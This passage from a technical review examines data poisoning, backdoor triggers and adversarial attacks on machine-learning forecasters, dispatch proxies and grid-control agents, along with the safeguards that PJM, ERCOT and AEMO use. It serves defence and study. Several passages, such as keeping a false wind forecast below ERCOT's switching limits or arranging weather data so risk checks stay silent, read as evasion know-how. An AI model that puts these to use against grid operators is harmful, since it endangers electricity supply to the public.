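The grid could not carry out the schedules behind the 220% and 277% gaps, so an operator would have to correct them first, and the final cost would depend on the correction. The figure for LOOP-LC is closer to a real loss. If the cheapest schedule for an hour costs $100,000, the poisoned model's schedule would cost about $111,000, compared with $103,800 from the clean model. LOOP-LC's protection takes more computing time, 0.07 seconds compared with 0.0002 for the penalty method, but this is still negligible for an operator who dispatches every five minutes.

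Agah and colleagues give no unit for the limit gap, so it can't be converted into overloaded lines or missing megawatts. They also used only 200 samples, which is very little for learning how the loads and line limits of a 200-bus grid interact. The penalty method's 11.4% cost gap on clean data suggests that, even before the attack, it had not learned the problem well. The study has no comparison with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the attacker's skill. Li and Mohammadi also helped develop LOOP-LC, so an independent test would be valuable.

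The attacker knew the dataset and roughly how the network was designed. That is plausible if the attacker is an insider or the model was trained on public test cases, but less so for an operator's private system. The 75% perturbation limit is harder to defend. It is relative, so a 100 MW load could become anything from 25 to 175 MW, whatever unit the file uses. Agah and colleagues considered changes of this size hard to detect because most of the numbers in their data were far below 1.

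Training data for a proxy are also easier to check than a load history. A conventional solver produces them, so an engineer can solve a few samples again and compare the answers. This simplified problem ignores losses, so total generation must equal total load. If the attacker changed only the loads, comparing the two totals in each sample would reveal the change. Agah and colleagues identify the transfer of data from the solver to the training program as a weak point, and comparing the file before and after the transfer would reveal any change made during it.

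The difference between the designs does seem likely to hold in larger tests. A model that can produce only permitted outputs can still waste money after poisoning, but it can't learn to break its built-in limits.

### Federated forecasting

Some forecasters never collect their training data in one place. In federated learning, many sites train one model together without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which usually averages them:

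w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

Here wᵢ holds the parameters from site i, and N is the number of sites. The server sends the average back, and the process repeats. This lets households keep their meter readings private, but the server can't inspect those readings for tampering. If one site sends altered parameters, the average shifts by the size of the alteration divided by N.

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested data poisoning with meter data from 20 Australian buildings. They paired the buildings, made one in each pair the attacker, and measured the errors at the honest one. The attacker either added random noise to its training data or used a small neural network to find the changes that most misled a substitute forecaster. It altered only the energy readings, not the weather or calendar data.

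At the largest setting, random noise raised the honest sites' load forecast error by 20% and their solar forecast error by 41% in relative terms. The designed changes raised them by 46% and 131%. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts suffered more because solar output is similar across buildings, so a pattern learned at one site can distort forecasts at the others. A model that combined several specialist networks was less vulnerable than an ordinary one, with solar error rising by 109% rather than 152%.

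The test was deliberately severe. One attacker in a group of two controls half of the average, and the largest changes probably covered most of the normal range of the data. Designed changes increased the error for net demand (consumption minus solar output) by 49% at a medium setting but by only 27% at the largest one. The test included so few buildings that chance may have influenced the results.

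The researchers then tried three defences, separately and together. They enlarged the groups from two to five, gave less weight to sites whose models performed badly on validation data, and let each honest site retrain the shared model on its own records. The table shows how much the error under the designed attack differed from that of the clean shared model. The last two columns are for a second attack, which targeted only late morning to midday.

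| Defence | Load, all day | Solar, all day | Load, midday attack | Solar, midday attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +10% | +45% |
| Groups of five | +1% | +35% | −4% | +14% |
| Weighted averaging | +4% | +2% | +13% | +10% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −2% | −4% | 0% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −12% | +1% |

Local retraining was the most reliable single defence, but part of the 11% gain probably has nothing to do with security. The clean baseline model was not retrained locally, and local retraining probably improves forecasts even without an attack. Retraining also depends on the site's own records being genuine, so it would not help a company whose central archive someone had falsified.

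Weighted averaging worked well against the designed all-day attack but poorly against random noise, which still raised the load error by 17%. It did not help load forecasts against the midday attack. An error confined to two hours hardly affects a model's average performance over a day, so the attacker may keep almost its full weight. If sites report their own losses, a dishonest site could also keep its weight by reporting a low figure. Sievers and colleagues describe a trusted validation set, but in the experiment they based the weights on each site's local validation loss.

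Another approach is to replace the average with a rule that extreme values can't dominate, such as the median, which also limited the effect of one false wind forecast in the earlier example. Computer scientists call such rules Byzantine-robust, and *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) cites several. A median works only if most participants are honest, so it could not protect groups of two. It may also ignore data from an honest household with unusual habits.

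An earlier defence tries to identify the dishonest sites instead. Sievers and colleagues describe a study by Qureshi and colleagues (2022) in which attackers degraded an LSTM load forecaster with noise or by reversing the signs of their updates. Clustering the updates made the shared model considerably more robust. False updates are easiest to separate when they look different from honest ones, which an attacker can try to imitate.

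### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, falsified training data teach a model to forecast accurately until a chosen trigger appears in its input. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which lists power consumption among the possible targets, assumes that the attacker can change the training data but does not know what kind of model will use them. The trigger must make the model forecast a false pattern that the attacker has chosen.

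The midday attack by Sievers and colleagues is a simple version of this idea, with the time of day as its trigger. For load, the error at other hours rose by only 2%, so a daily average would hide most of the effect. For solar, it rose by 25% at other hours, which would make the attack easier to notice. The trigger fires every day, so an engineer who plotted the error by hour would soon find the attack. A rarer trigger, such as a holiday or extreme weather, would leave fewer days to notice a problem. Sievers and colleagues mention both of these triggers but tested only the midday window.

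Their attack made midday forecasts less accurate but did not steer them towards a chosen value. An attacker who controlled both the timing and the direction of the error could do more harm. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies this threat through backdoors in forecasts used to operate local distribution networks, where the attacker aims to disrupt the network. The attacker still has to deliver the trigger at the right moment. If the trigger is a pattern in recent meter readings, the attacker must falsify those readings too, which requires access to both stored and live data.

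### What checks on training data can catch

Data validation, the first defence, can find impossible values, sudden jumps and loads that don't fit the temperature. It can also check totals. In the competition data that Luo and colleagues used, one series is the sum of 20 zones, so an attacker who changed only the total would leave a mismatch in every altered hour. These checks would probably catch most of the random changes in the benchmark and many of the 75% changes in the proxy study, but a slow drift across all zones could pass them.

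Version control would expose that drift if it entered after the records were first stored. The company keeps dated copies of its data in a separate system and compares them before each retraining. Any change to an old record, however small, needs an explanation. This comparison can't detect readings that were already false when they arrived, such as those from customers who profit by inflating their recorded consumption. Someone also has to review the differences caused by legitimate corrections to meter data.

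Testing on protected data, which the attacker can't alter, looks for the effect of poisoning instead of its traces. An ordinary test can miss a false history completely if the test records come from the same archive. Suppose an attacker raises every stored load by 10%. The model then forecasts 1.1f where it would have forecast f, and the stored load is 1.1L instead of L. The percentage error in the test is

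|1.1f − 1.1L| / 1.1L = |f − L| / L

which is exactly the error of a clean model. On genuine loads, the forecasts would be about 10% too high. A few weeks of recent readings from a separate metering system would reveal this before the model went into service.

Testing a model on protected data gives much less assurance against hidden triggers, because the attacker makes the model behave normally on clean inputs. Testing hours, holidays and extreme weather separately could reveal triggers tied to those conditions, but engineers can't try every possible pattern of readings. Comparing the archive with its saved copies works better, since the attacker has to alter the records to plant the trigger. If the records have changed, the company can retrain the model on a copy from before the intrusion, provided it kept one.

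## Mathematical checks and adversarial tests of learned dispatch

False data can make a dispatch program issue unsafe instructions even when the program works as designed. This is true of conventional solvers as well as neural networks, so learned dispatch has to be judged by how much it adds to the harm that false data can already cause with a conventional solver.

### False line ratings in a conventional solver

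Every transmission line has a rating, the most power it can carry without overheating. Fixed ratings are based on unfavourable weather for the season, while dynamic ratings change with actual conditions. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *POWER Variable Ratings* (2024), lines also have higher emergency ratings, which allow extra flow for 15 to 30 minutes or for two to four hours before the operator has to reduce it.

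Shelar, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Compromising Security of Economic Dispatch in Power System Operations*, studied an attacker who falsifies dynamic ratings. Each false rating stays within the range that the line could plausibly have. The attacker chooses them to maximize

100 × (flow / true rating − 1)

on the worst-affected line, knowing that the solver will pick the cheapest dispatch that the false ratings allow.

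In their small example, two generators supply a 300 MW load. Each has a direct line to the load with a true rating of 150 MW, and a third line joins the generators. Generator 2 is cheaper, but running it alone would overload its direct line, so each generator produces 150 MW. The attacker changes the ratings used in the dispatch to 100 MW for generator 1's line and 200 MW for generator 2's. The cheapest dispatch now has generator 2 produce all 300 MW. A third of this power takes the electrically longer path through generator 1's line, and the other 200 MW flows over generator 2's direct line, 33% above its true rating.

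Whether such an overload disconnects the line depends on the line's emergency rating and how soon the operator notices. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) lists the extensive knowledge the attack also requires: the network's layout, the power entering and leaving each bus, the line limits, and the plants' costs and capacities. The attacker in the study has already broken into the control centre's server, a far deeper intrusion than altering a weather feed. On a 118-bus grid, Shelar and colleagues found that the real overloads could be smaller than the attacker's simplified equations predicted. Their suggested defences include running a second copy of the dispatch program and comparing the results.

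The small example also omits the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after any one line or plant fails. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 150 MW. The operator lets them carry only 75 MW each, so that either can take over the other's flow. If an attacker raises both ratings to 200 MW, the lines carry 100 MW each, which is still safe. An overload occurs only if one line fails and the other has to carry 200 MW.

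In the simulated control centre described in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), false meter readings did not easily overload lines in normal operation. Even a more sophisticated attack could only cause overloads that would occur after a failure. In one test in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), the attacker predicted an overload on the target line at every attack size, but the actual flow did not change because the false loads had not affected any of the limits constraining the dispatch.

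*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports that an attacker who can repeat the operator's calculations could cause chosen lines, and sometimes others, to overload after a failure. So false readings mainly remove the margin that protects the grid from the next failure when a conventional solver uses N−1 checks.

### Keeping a neural network within limits

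To train an optimization proxy, engineers solve tens of thousands of optimal power flow problems in advance, and a neural network learns from the solutions to predict generator outputs directly from loads. A solver reports failure if it can't satisfy every limit, but an ordinary neural network always produces an answer, even if the grid can't carry it out. Researchers have tried three ways to keep these answers within limits.

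**Penalties in training.** Engineers add a penalty to the training error whenever an output breaks a limit. In simplified form, the network minimizes the average of

(error in generator output)² + Λ × (amount beyond the limit)²

where Λ sets how heavily violations count. The penalty acts only at the loads used in training.

The simplest way to repair a dispatch after the network produces it is clamping. If the network assigns 320 MW to a plant with a 300 MW limit, clamping lowers the figure to 300 MW. Other plants must then supply the missing 20 MW, which changes the flows on the lines. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, warn that forcing outputs within generator limits can also make the dispatch more expensive. More elaborate repairs, such as DC3, may run out of steps before they satisfy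 every limit.

**Designs that cannot leave the permitted region.** For one plant this is easy. The network produces a number s between 0 and 1, and the plant's output is

minimum + s × (maximum − minimum)

Line limits are harder because each depends on many plants at once. LOOP-LC, from the poisoning experiments, is a design that handles them too.

### What a worst-case guarantee proves

Testing a network on sample loads shows how it behaves at those loads. A worst-case guarantee covers every load in a range, including those that nobody has tested. Consider a proxy with a single neuron, which sets one plant's output P from one load d, both in megawatts:

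P = 60 + 1.5 × max(0, d − 70)

The max function is the neuron. It outputs zero until the load passes 70 MW, then rises with the load. The plant's limit is 100 MW, and the load ranges from 60 to 100 MW. An engineer who tries loads of 62, 71, 80, 88 and 95 MW gets plant outputs of 60, 61.5, 75, 87 and 97.5 MW, all within the limit.

To prove a bound, the engineer considers two cases. At loads up to 70 MW the neuron is off and the output is always 60 MW. Above 70 MW the neuron is on and the output follows a straight line, so its highest value must lie at one end of the interval. At a load of 100 MW the output is 105 MW. No permitted load can therefore push the plant more than 5 MW beyond its limit, and the worst case occurs at 100 MW.

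Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied this method to neural networks with 150 neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. A solver represents each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1, then rules out large groups of combinations at once. Preparing the problem and finding the worst violations took about five minutes on average on a laptop.

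### Small average errors, large worst cases

Venzke and colleagues trained networks on a simplified power flow problem that holds voltages constant. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They solved 100,000 random cases for each grid, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. The table compares the largest generator-limit violation across all 100,000 cases with the proven worst case, averaged over five trained networks.

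| Grid | Maximum total load (MW) | Average error in generator output | Largest violation in the samples (MW) | Proven worst violation (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6,254 | 0.07% | 52 | 271 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 0.01% | 4 | 24 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 0.31% | 149 | 998 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 | 0.61% | 228 | 1,563 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 0.90% | 475 | 3,659 |

On the 118-bus grid, a neural network with an average error of less than a third of one percent could exceed a generator's limit by 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. The gap was even wider for the grid's lines, where the worst violation in the samples was 16 MW but the proven worst case was 511 MW. The 57-bus grid was the only one with proof that no permitted load could overload a line.

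The samples missed these cases because the worst loads lay at the edges of the permitted range, and random sampling rarely puts many loads near their limits at once. If a large violation requires ten loads each to fall within a particular tenth of their range, and the loads vary independently, each sample has a one in ten billion chance of finding it. A test with 100,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

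Another part of the explanation is how the network balances supply and demand. It predicts the output of every generator but one, and the remaining generator supplies the rest of the load. Errors in the other predictions can therefore add up at this generator, which had the worst violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

Venzke and colleagues found that training on a wider range of loads than the operator intends to use greatly reduces the problem. In tests on three of the grids, restricting each load to between 68% and 92% of its maximum cut every worst-case measure to less than a fifth of its original value. An operator could use such a network only within the narrower range and switch to a conventional solver for other loads.

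Real loads tend to rise and fall together, so some of the proven worst cases may never occur naturally, and the guarantees may be too pessimistic for everyday operation. They are a better guide to the danger from an attacker, who isn't limited to natural combinations of loads.

### Training against the worst case

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tested whether penalties reduce the proven worst-case violation as well as the average. Their most complete version penalizes a network for departing from the mathematical conditions that an optimal dispatch must satisfy. These conditions can be checked without knowing the optimal dispatch, so training can include many loads for which nobody has computed it.

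This cut the worst generator violation from 365 to 133 MW on the 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on the 118-bus grid, and from 1,725 to 696 MW on the 162-bus grid. The 696 MW violation is still about 10% of that grid's maximum load. Training took almost three times as long, and the resulting dispatch was not always cheaper. On the 162-bus grid, its worst-case excess cost rose from 58% to 69%.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, went further by penalizing the worst case. They also used the full problem, which includes voltages and has nonlinear equations. At each training step, a fast method encloses the network between simpler functions to calculate an upper bound on its violations, and training then lowers this bound. A slower, more precise method checks the finished network.

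Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. The power network predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the resulting flows. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple equations calculate everything else from those voltages. The table shows the proven bounds before and after the new training, in per-unit values. One unit of power is normally 100 MW in these test grids, and one unit of voltage is the normal voltage.

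| Grid | Generator output, power network | Generator output, voltage network | Bus voltage, voltage network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 2.37 → 1.31 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 6.06 → 1.14 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 29.73 → 16.50 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 38.86 → 4.11 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

Random testing again gave much more favourable results. In 5,000 test cases per grid, the power network never exceeded a generator's output limit, with or without the new training. For the voltage network, the new training also eliminated the proven line violations on the 57-bus grid and reduced them at least sevenfold on the others.

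Some of the "before" figures are too large to take literally. On the 793-bus grid, 3,820 units would be 382,000 MW, almost 30 times the total load. Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds, and a search that stops early can leave a bound far above the true worst case. They explain that the ordinary networks were especially hard to check.

The true worst case must lie between the largest violation in the tests and the proven bound. For generator output in the 118-bus voltage network, the worst case was between 1.21 and 70.98 units before the new training and between 1.48 and 2.32 after. The training produced a network that is easier to check, but these figures don't prove that its true worst case is smaller.

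The remaining violations are also too large for routine use. A bus voltage 0.35 units beyond its limit is off by 35% of the normal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that violations of this size may need to be reduced further. They suggest clamping generator outputs, since operators control these directly, but clamping does not work for voltages and line flows, which depend on the whole dispatch.

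Each design also has a drawback. The power network runs 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver and always balances supply and demand. However, its line flows come from a separate program that the verification method can't analyse, and tests on the 300-bus grid found line violations of more than one unit. The voltage network is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster and can be checked completely, but its predicted power doesn't match demand exactly at every bus. On the 793-bus grid, the new training raised the average mismatch at an individual load from 10.5% to 15.1%.

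### Valid answers for the wrong load

A worst-case guarantee applies to a dispatch only at the load that the neural network received. If the true load is x and an attacker replaces it with x′, the network returns f(x′). The guarantee bounds how far f(x′) can violate the grid's limits at load x′, but the operator needs a dispatch that suits x.

Suppose customers are drawing 950 MW but a verified proxy receives a demand figure of 900 MW. It returns generator outputs that add up to 900 MW and respect every limit, so the grid is 50 MW short until reserve makes up the difference. A conventional solver given the same figure would leave the same shortage. If the attacker also shifts load between buses in the data, the real flows may overload a line that looks safe in the calculation.

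A guarantee can limit the additional danger from the neural network's own errors. Without one, an attacker can look for loads at which the proxy's answer is furthest from the solver's. In the 118-bus network of Venzke and colleagues, the proxy's dispatch could exceed a generator's limit by almost 1,000 MW, even though every load was within its permitted range. If the proxy has a tight guarantee, the attacker can gain little beyond what the same false loads would achieve against a solver.

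The guarantee also holds only under the conditions the engineers checked. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed network layout, so taking a line out for maintenance would require a new proof. Giraud and colleagues leave limits on how fast plants can change output to future work.

These proxies take only loads as inputs, and the line ratings are fixed during training, so an attacker who falsified a dynamic rating during operation could not influence them. For the same reason, they would not account for a genuine reduction in a rating on a hot day. A proxy that accepted current ratings as inputs could account for the reduction, but it would be exposed to the attack that Shelar and colleagues studied.

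### Controllers trained by trial and error

A proxy approximates a solver's solution for one moment, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning makes a sequence of decisions. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. They can change generator output and switch the connections between lines, and a run ends early if the grid blacks out.

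Pan and colleagues tested leading agents from the 2020 competitions on simulated grids with 36 substations and 59 lines. The attacker could disconnect at most one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. It did not falsify any data, so the experiment measures how agents cope with grid damage they can observe.

One attacker chose lines at random, another favoured heavily loaded lines, and a third was a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for making the grid agent fail. The table gives the average time before a blackout for one winning agent, KAIST, converted from steps to hours. The maximum was 72 hours.

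| Attacker | KAIST, ordinary training | KAIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| Random lines | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 3.7 | 34.9 |
| Learned attacker | 3.8 | 27.8 |

With ordinary training, the learned attacker did no better than one that simply favoured heavily loaded lines. Much of the vulnerability was therefore to the loss of an important line, whether or not a learned attacker chose it. Learning which lines to attack made more difference against PARL, the winner of another of the competitions. It lasted the full 72 hours without an attack, about nine hours with random outages, and only 35 minutes against the learned attacker.

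An attacker trained on one agent could also defeat others. After training on the KAIST agent, it cut the survival time of the third-placed NANYANG agent from about 38 hours to eight. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not enough protection. The attacker had probably learned which lines the grid depends on, and those lines stay the same when the operator replaces the agent.

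Adversarial training improved the KAIST agent's performance even without an attack, whereas in most of the forecasting studies it made ordinary predictions less accurate. Training on false data does little to help a forecaster when its inputs are genuine, but a grid agent also has to handle ordinary outages and maintenance, so training with missing lines helps it in normal operation too. The improvement probably didn't come from extra training alone, because training with random outages raised survival without an attack by less than an hour.

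The agents are harder to compare with conventional control because Pan and colleagues did not test a rule-based controller. On their scale, an agent that takes no action on an undamaged grid scores 0, and one that controls it perfectly scores 100. KAIST scored 41 without an attack and −81 against the learned attacker, but they do not report what an inactive agent would have scored with the same lines missing. Disconnecting some lines caused an immediate blackout, and the researchers removed these from the attacker's choices. The simulated grid therefore did not satisfy the N−1 rule to begin with, and a conventional controller might have struggled too.

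These results are five years old, and they don't carry over directly to other learned controllers. For example, agents that regulate voltage on local networks rely on measurements of voltage and solar output. An attacker might mislead them with false readings alone, which this experiment did not test.

The improved KAIST agent was also trained and tested against the same fixed attacker. A new attacker, trained on the improved agent, might find weaknesses the old one missed. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, found this kind of false confidence in dispatch without a neural network. Their program alternated between improving the dispatch and searching for the line outages that would harm it most. On a 14-bus grid, the final dispatch withstood all ten outages the program had found. But when they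 tried a million random outages, 17.7% pushed the grid past a voltage or power limit.

The search had found outages that looked worse than similar ones but had missed more harmful ones elsewhere. The random cases could weaken several lines at once, so the 17.7% does not predict how often a real grid would fail. Dawson and Fan's alternative samples a varied set of outages, weighing how likely each is against how much harm it would do. None of the random outages was then worse than the ones it had predicted. The resulting dispatch cost more on average. Finding it took about two minutes for the 14-bus grid and 24 minutes for a 57-bus grid, which is too slow for an operator who issues new instructions every five minutes.

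## What grid operators use and the safeguards they keep

PJM and ERCOT both use learned load forecasts in daily operation, whereas the learned dispatch models and grid agents in the previous section ran only in simulation. Both operators also keep other forecasts, human forecasters and spare capacity, mainly to cope with ordinary errors. Whether these safeguards would stop an error caused by an attacker depends largely on whether they rely on the same data as the learned forecast.

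### Models in live use

PJM (2023) describes its hourly load forecast as one of its first applications of machine learning. The forecast covers ten zones and looks seven days ahead. Some of its neural networks use past load and temperature, while others are for humid days or sudden weather changes. PJM also runs programs that search for past days with similar weather.

PJM uses the hourly forecast for day-ahead unit commitment and for deciding whether a plant or line can go out of service for maintenance. For economic dispatch, PJM fits a smooth curve every five minutes that runs from the latest measured loads into the hourly forecast. The curve stays close to actual load for the next few minutes, so a false hourly forecast affects dispatch less than it affects decisions PJM makes hours ahead.

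Woodfin and Billo (2024) told ERCOT's directors in *Board Education* that the company's own load models combine neural networks with linear regression. The models use weather data from 49 stations and produce a new seven-day forecast every hour. ERCOT (2022) says it uses the forecast to coordinate outages and for reliability unit commitment, the process by which it orders extra plants to run.

ERCOT can choose between wind forecasts from two outside companies. According to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, since 2017 ERCOT has automatically copied the newest wind and solar forecasts into the operating plans that list what each plant expects to produce. All of ERCOT's look-ahead studies use those plans. ERCOT made this change to give every study the latest forecast, but a false forecast would spread just as quickly.

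ERCOT's two newer tools, for battery charge and large flexible loads, average the outputs of seven kinds of model and add an LSTM for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in an internal web tool for analysing market problems. The table shows how far each use of machine learning has progressed.

| Operator and tool | Status | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, load forecast | Live | Unit commitment, outages, dispatch |
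| ERCOT, load forecast | Live | Extra plant commitment, outages |
| ERCOT, battery and flexible-load forecasts | Live | Staff analysis |
| ERCOT, detector for wrong prices and dispatch inputs | In development | Market review |
| ERCOT, faster security-constrained optimal power flow | Proposed | Network security studies |
| ERCOT, language models that recommend emergency actions | Proposed | Load shedding, demand response |
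| PJM, power exchange forecast | Abandoned | None |

ERCOT says AI adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to explain what the models do. It also describes much of its stored data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. Such data would make it easier for an attacker to poison a training set unnoticed, because engineers already expect to find errors in it.

Outside North America, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has a national wind forecasting system. A claim by wind-farm owners over a scheduling error, *In the Dispute Resolution Panel at Melbourne*, refers to the system but does not show that it is a learned model. AEMO's procedures are useful here because they set out how an operator deals with wrong dispatch inputs, whatever produced them.

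### Checks on incoming data

A false input first has to pass data checks. In Western Australia, where AEMO also runs the market, it selects and checks the data before each dispatch calculation. If a value is unsuitable, AEMO looks for a substitute from another source. If it can't find a substitute for data the calculation needs, it does not run the calculation for that interval, according to the consultation draft of AEMO's *WEM Procedure Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023).

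This procedure works well for missing feeds and impossible values. If weather data had gaps like those Xu and Teng's attacker created, for example, AEMO would look for another source instead of filling them in automatically. But it would have no reason to replace a false value that looked plausible.

ERCOT currently uses fixed rules to find incorrect prices, which takes a lot of staff time and is prone to error. It is developing a replacement that checks dispatch inputs as well as prices. The new system combines machine-learning models with standard statistical tests such as the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average. ERCOT reports that in early results the new system is faster and better at identifying the causes of errors.

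A z-score is a weak test for small changes. If the temperature at 5 p.m. in July varies with a standard deviation of 8°F, the 4°F change in the Swiss load study would move a reading by only half a standard deviation, too little by itself to trigger an alarm set at three. Lowering the threshold to half a standard deviation would flag most ordinary days. Comparing providers is more promising, because their forecasts for the same hour usually differ by much less than the weather varies from day to day.

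Operators also need a procedure for responding to alarms. Walter and colleagues describe a PJM project that used machine learning to find unusual bids in a financial market linked to grid congestion. The program found outliers, but an outlier did not show that anyone had done something wrong. PJM had no procedure for acting on the outliers and relied on volunteers to watch the results. The Western Australian rule avoids this problem because it requires a specific action when a check fails.

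### Several forecasts from different suppliers

False weather data that passes the checks is still combined with other forecasts. PJM buys weather forecasts from three companies and averages them, adjusting each company's weight according to its past performance.

PJM's figures show how much averaging the three forecasts helps. Its load changes by between about 400 and 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, with the largest changes on hot days. If an attacker made one company's temperature forecast 4°F too low on such a day, and the three had equal weights, the average would fall by 1.33°F and the expected load by about 3,500 MW, or 2.3% of a true peak of 150,000 MW. If all three forecasts were 4°F too low, the expected load would fall by 10,400 MW, or 6.9% of that peak.

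So averaging removes two thirds of the error, but the remaining third is still as large as the output of several large power plants. The calculation also assumes that the load model responds to temperature as customers do. If small changes in its inputs could shift its forecast sharply, as with the Swiss networks, a carefully arranged change to those inputs could do more damage. The weights add another weakness because the company with the best record has the most influence on the average, which makes it the most useful one to compromise.

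ERCOT uses more sources. In June 2024 it had four global weather models and three vendor forecasts, with contracts that would raise the total to 14. It produces four load forecasts with its own model, each from different weather data, and gets two more from its control-room software. A seventh forecast, called M, is the average of these six. If false weather data lowers one of the six by 3,000 MW, M falls by only 500 MW.

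That protection depends on which forecast ERCOT uses. In *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments*, M. Khan describes load forecasts tied to particular weather models, from which ERCOT picks a final one. If it picks the forecast based on the false weather, the full 3,000 MW error goes into the operating studies, though ERCOT can still compare that forecast with the other five.

One of the four internal forecasts is deliberately cautious and uses the most extreme day-ahead weather forecast for each zone. An attacker would have to alter every source that predicts a heat wave to hide it from this forecast, but might be able to invent one by altering a single source. This is a sensible trade for an operator who mainly fears a shortage, because missing a real heat wave is more dangerous than preparing for a false one.

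Counting forecasts can, however, overstate how independent they are. ERCOT's four internal forecasts use the same load model, so disagreement among them can reveal false weather data but not a poisoned model. To detect a poisoned model, ERCOT would have to look at the forecasts from its control-room software or from the outside vendor it was adding in 2024. Several weather forecasts may also come through the same company. In 2022, two companies delivered all seven that ERCOT used, so someone who tampered with one company's deliveries might have affected several of them.

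### Forecasters who can override the model

PJM's dispatchers adjust the load forecast throughout their shift, with help from a forecasting team. PJM's *Load Forecasting Education* (2020) describes these adjustments to the current and next-day forecasts as a matter of experience and judgement. One PJM tool lists similar past days for the dispatcher to choose from. A dispatcher might doubt a load forecast of 120,000 MW if load reached 135,000 MW on every comparable day. But the tool matches days by weather, so a false weather forecast could distort the load forecast and also lead the tool to list the wrong days. The load on those days would then agree with the distorted forecast.

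A dispatcher can notice only errors that stand out from ordinary ones. PJM's average error for hourly peaks was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). On a 100,000 MW peak, that is 1,170 MW. An experienced dispatcher would probably question a forecast 10,000 MW too low, but one 1,500 MW too low would look only slightly worse than usual.

ERCOT has more explicit rules for wind. ERCOT (2025), in the operating manual for its Reliability Risk Desk, tells operators to consider switching to the other company's wind forecast in any of these cases, provided the other forecast has been more accurate:

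- the forecast in use has exceeded the available wind output by more than 2,000 MW for at least three hours
- it has exceeded it by 3,000 MW for at least one hour
- there is a reliability concern

The manual also warns against switching back and forth for small gains in accuracy. An attacker who kept the error at 1,900 MW would stay below both numerical limits, though operators could still act on a reliability concern.

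The rule's greater weakness is timing, because it compares past forecasts with past output and so works against a supplier whose data have already been wrong for several hours. If an attacker falsified only tomorrow evening's wind forecast, the supplier would look accurate all day today, and operators would have no reason under the rule to switch until the shortage had begun. ERCOT has been able to override a wind forecast by hand since 2015, but somebody first has to suspect that the forecast is wrong. Mago notes in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT* that ERCOT has a meteorologist who monitors the weather models, and this person is probably the best placed to spot a false forecast.

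After a bad forecast, engineers can look for the cause with a backcast, in which they rerun the current load model with the weather that actually occurred and compare the result with the actual load. ERCOT uses backcasts to measure the model's own error. They would also help separate the two main kinds of attack. If someone falsified the weather forecast, the model should do well in the backcast, which uses the true weather. A poisoned model should do badly in both the original forecast and the backcast.

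Backcasting works only if the records of actual weather and load are genuine. ERCOT publishes its results as monthly averages, and a 10% error on one day adds only a third of a percentage point to a 30-day average. PJM's forecasting team also uses backcasts but reviews errors every day, so it has a better chance of spotting a single bad forecast.

### Reserve and further commitment

When a false forecast gets past the forecasters, reserves have to cover the difference. ERCOT sizes two reserve products, one available within ten minutes and the other within 30, using past errors in its net-load forecasts made half an hour and six hours ahead. It covers a larger share of past errors for hours when net load may rise steeply. These reserves handle errors like those in the record, but a deliberate error may be larger.

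ERCOT calculates its reserve needs once a year and acknowledges that this could sometimes underestimate the reserve needed for reliability. It would record successful attacks as forecast errors, which might lead it to buy more reserve, but possibly not until the following year.

Starting more plants during the day gives better protection against a large error. ERCOT's risk desk checks the coming hours for a shortage of "online room", the scheduled generation left over after expected demand. Operators allow for uncertainty by assuming load could be higher than forecast and wind and solar output lower.

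This check can miss a manipulated load forecast because it starts from the forecast it is supposed to test. In a hypothetical example, ERCOT expects a load of 60,000 MW and has scheduled 62,000 MW of generation, a surplus of 2,000 MW. The operator subtracts 1,500 MW for possible load error and 2,000 MW for possible wind error, which leaves −1,500 MW and indicates a possible shortage. If an attacker lowers the load forecast by 5%, to 57,000 MW, the same calculation gives +1,500 MW and the operator gets no warning.

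ERCOT tells operators to use smaller margins when recent uncertainty matches the average for the season and time of day, and larger ones when they expect volatile conditions. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker could choose a day that looks calm, when margins are small, or falsify weather data so that a stormy day looks calm.

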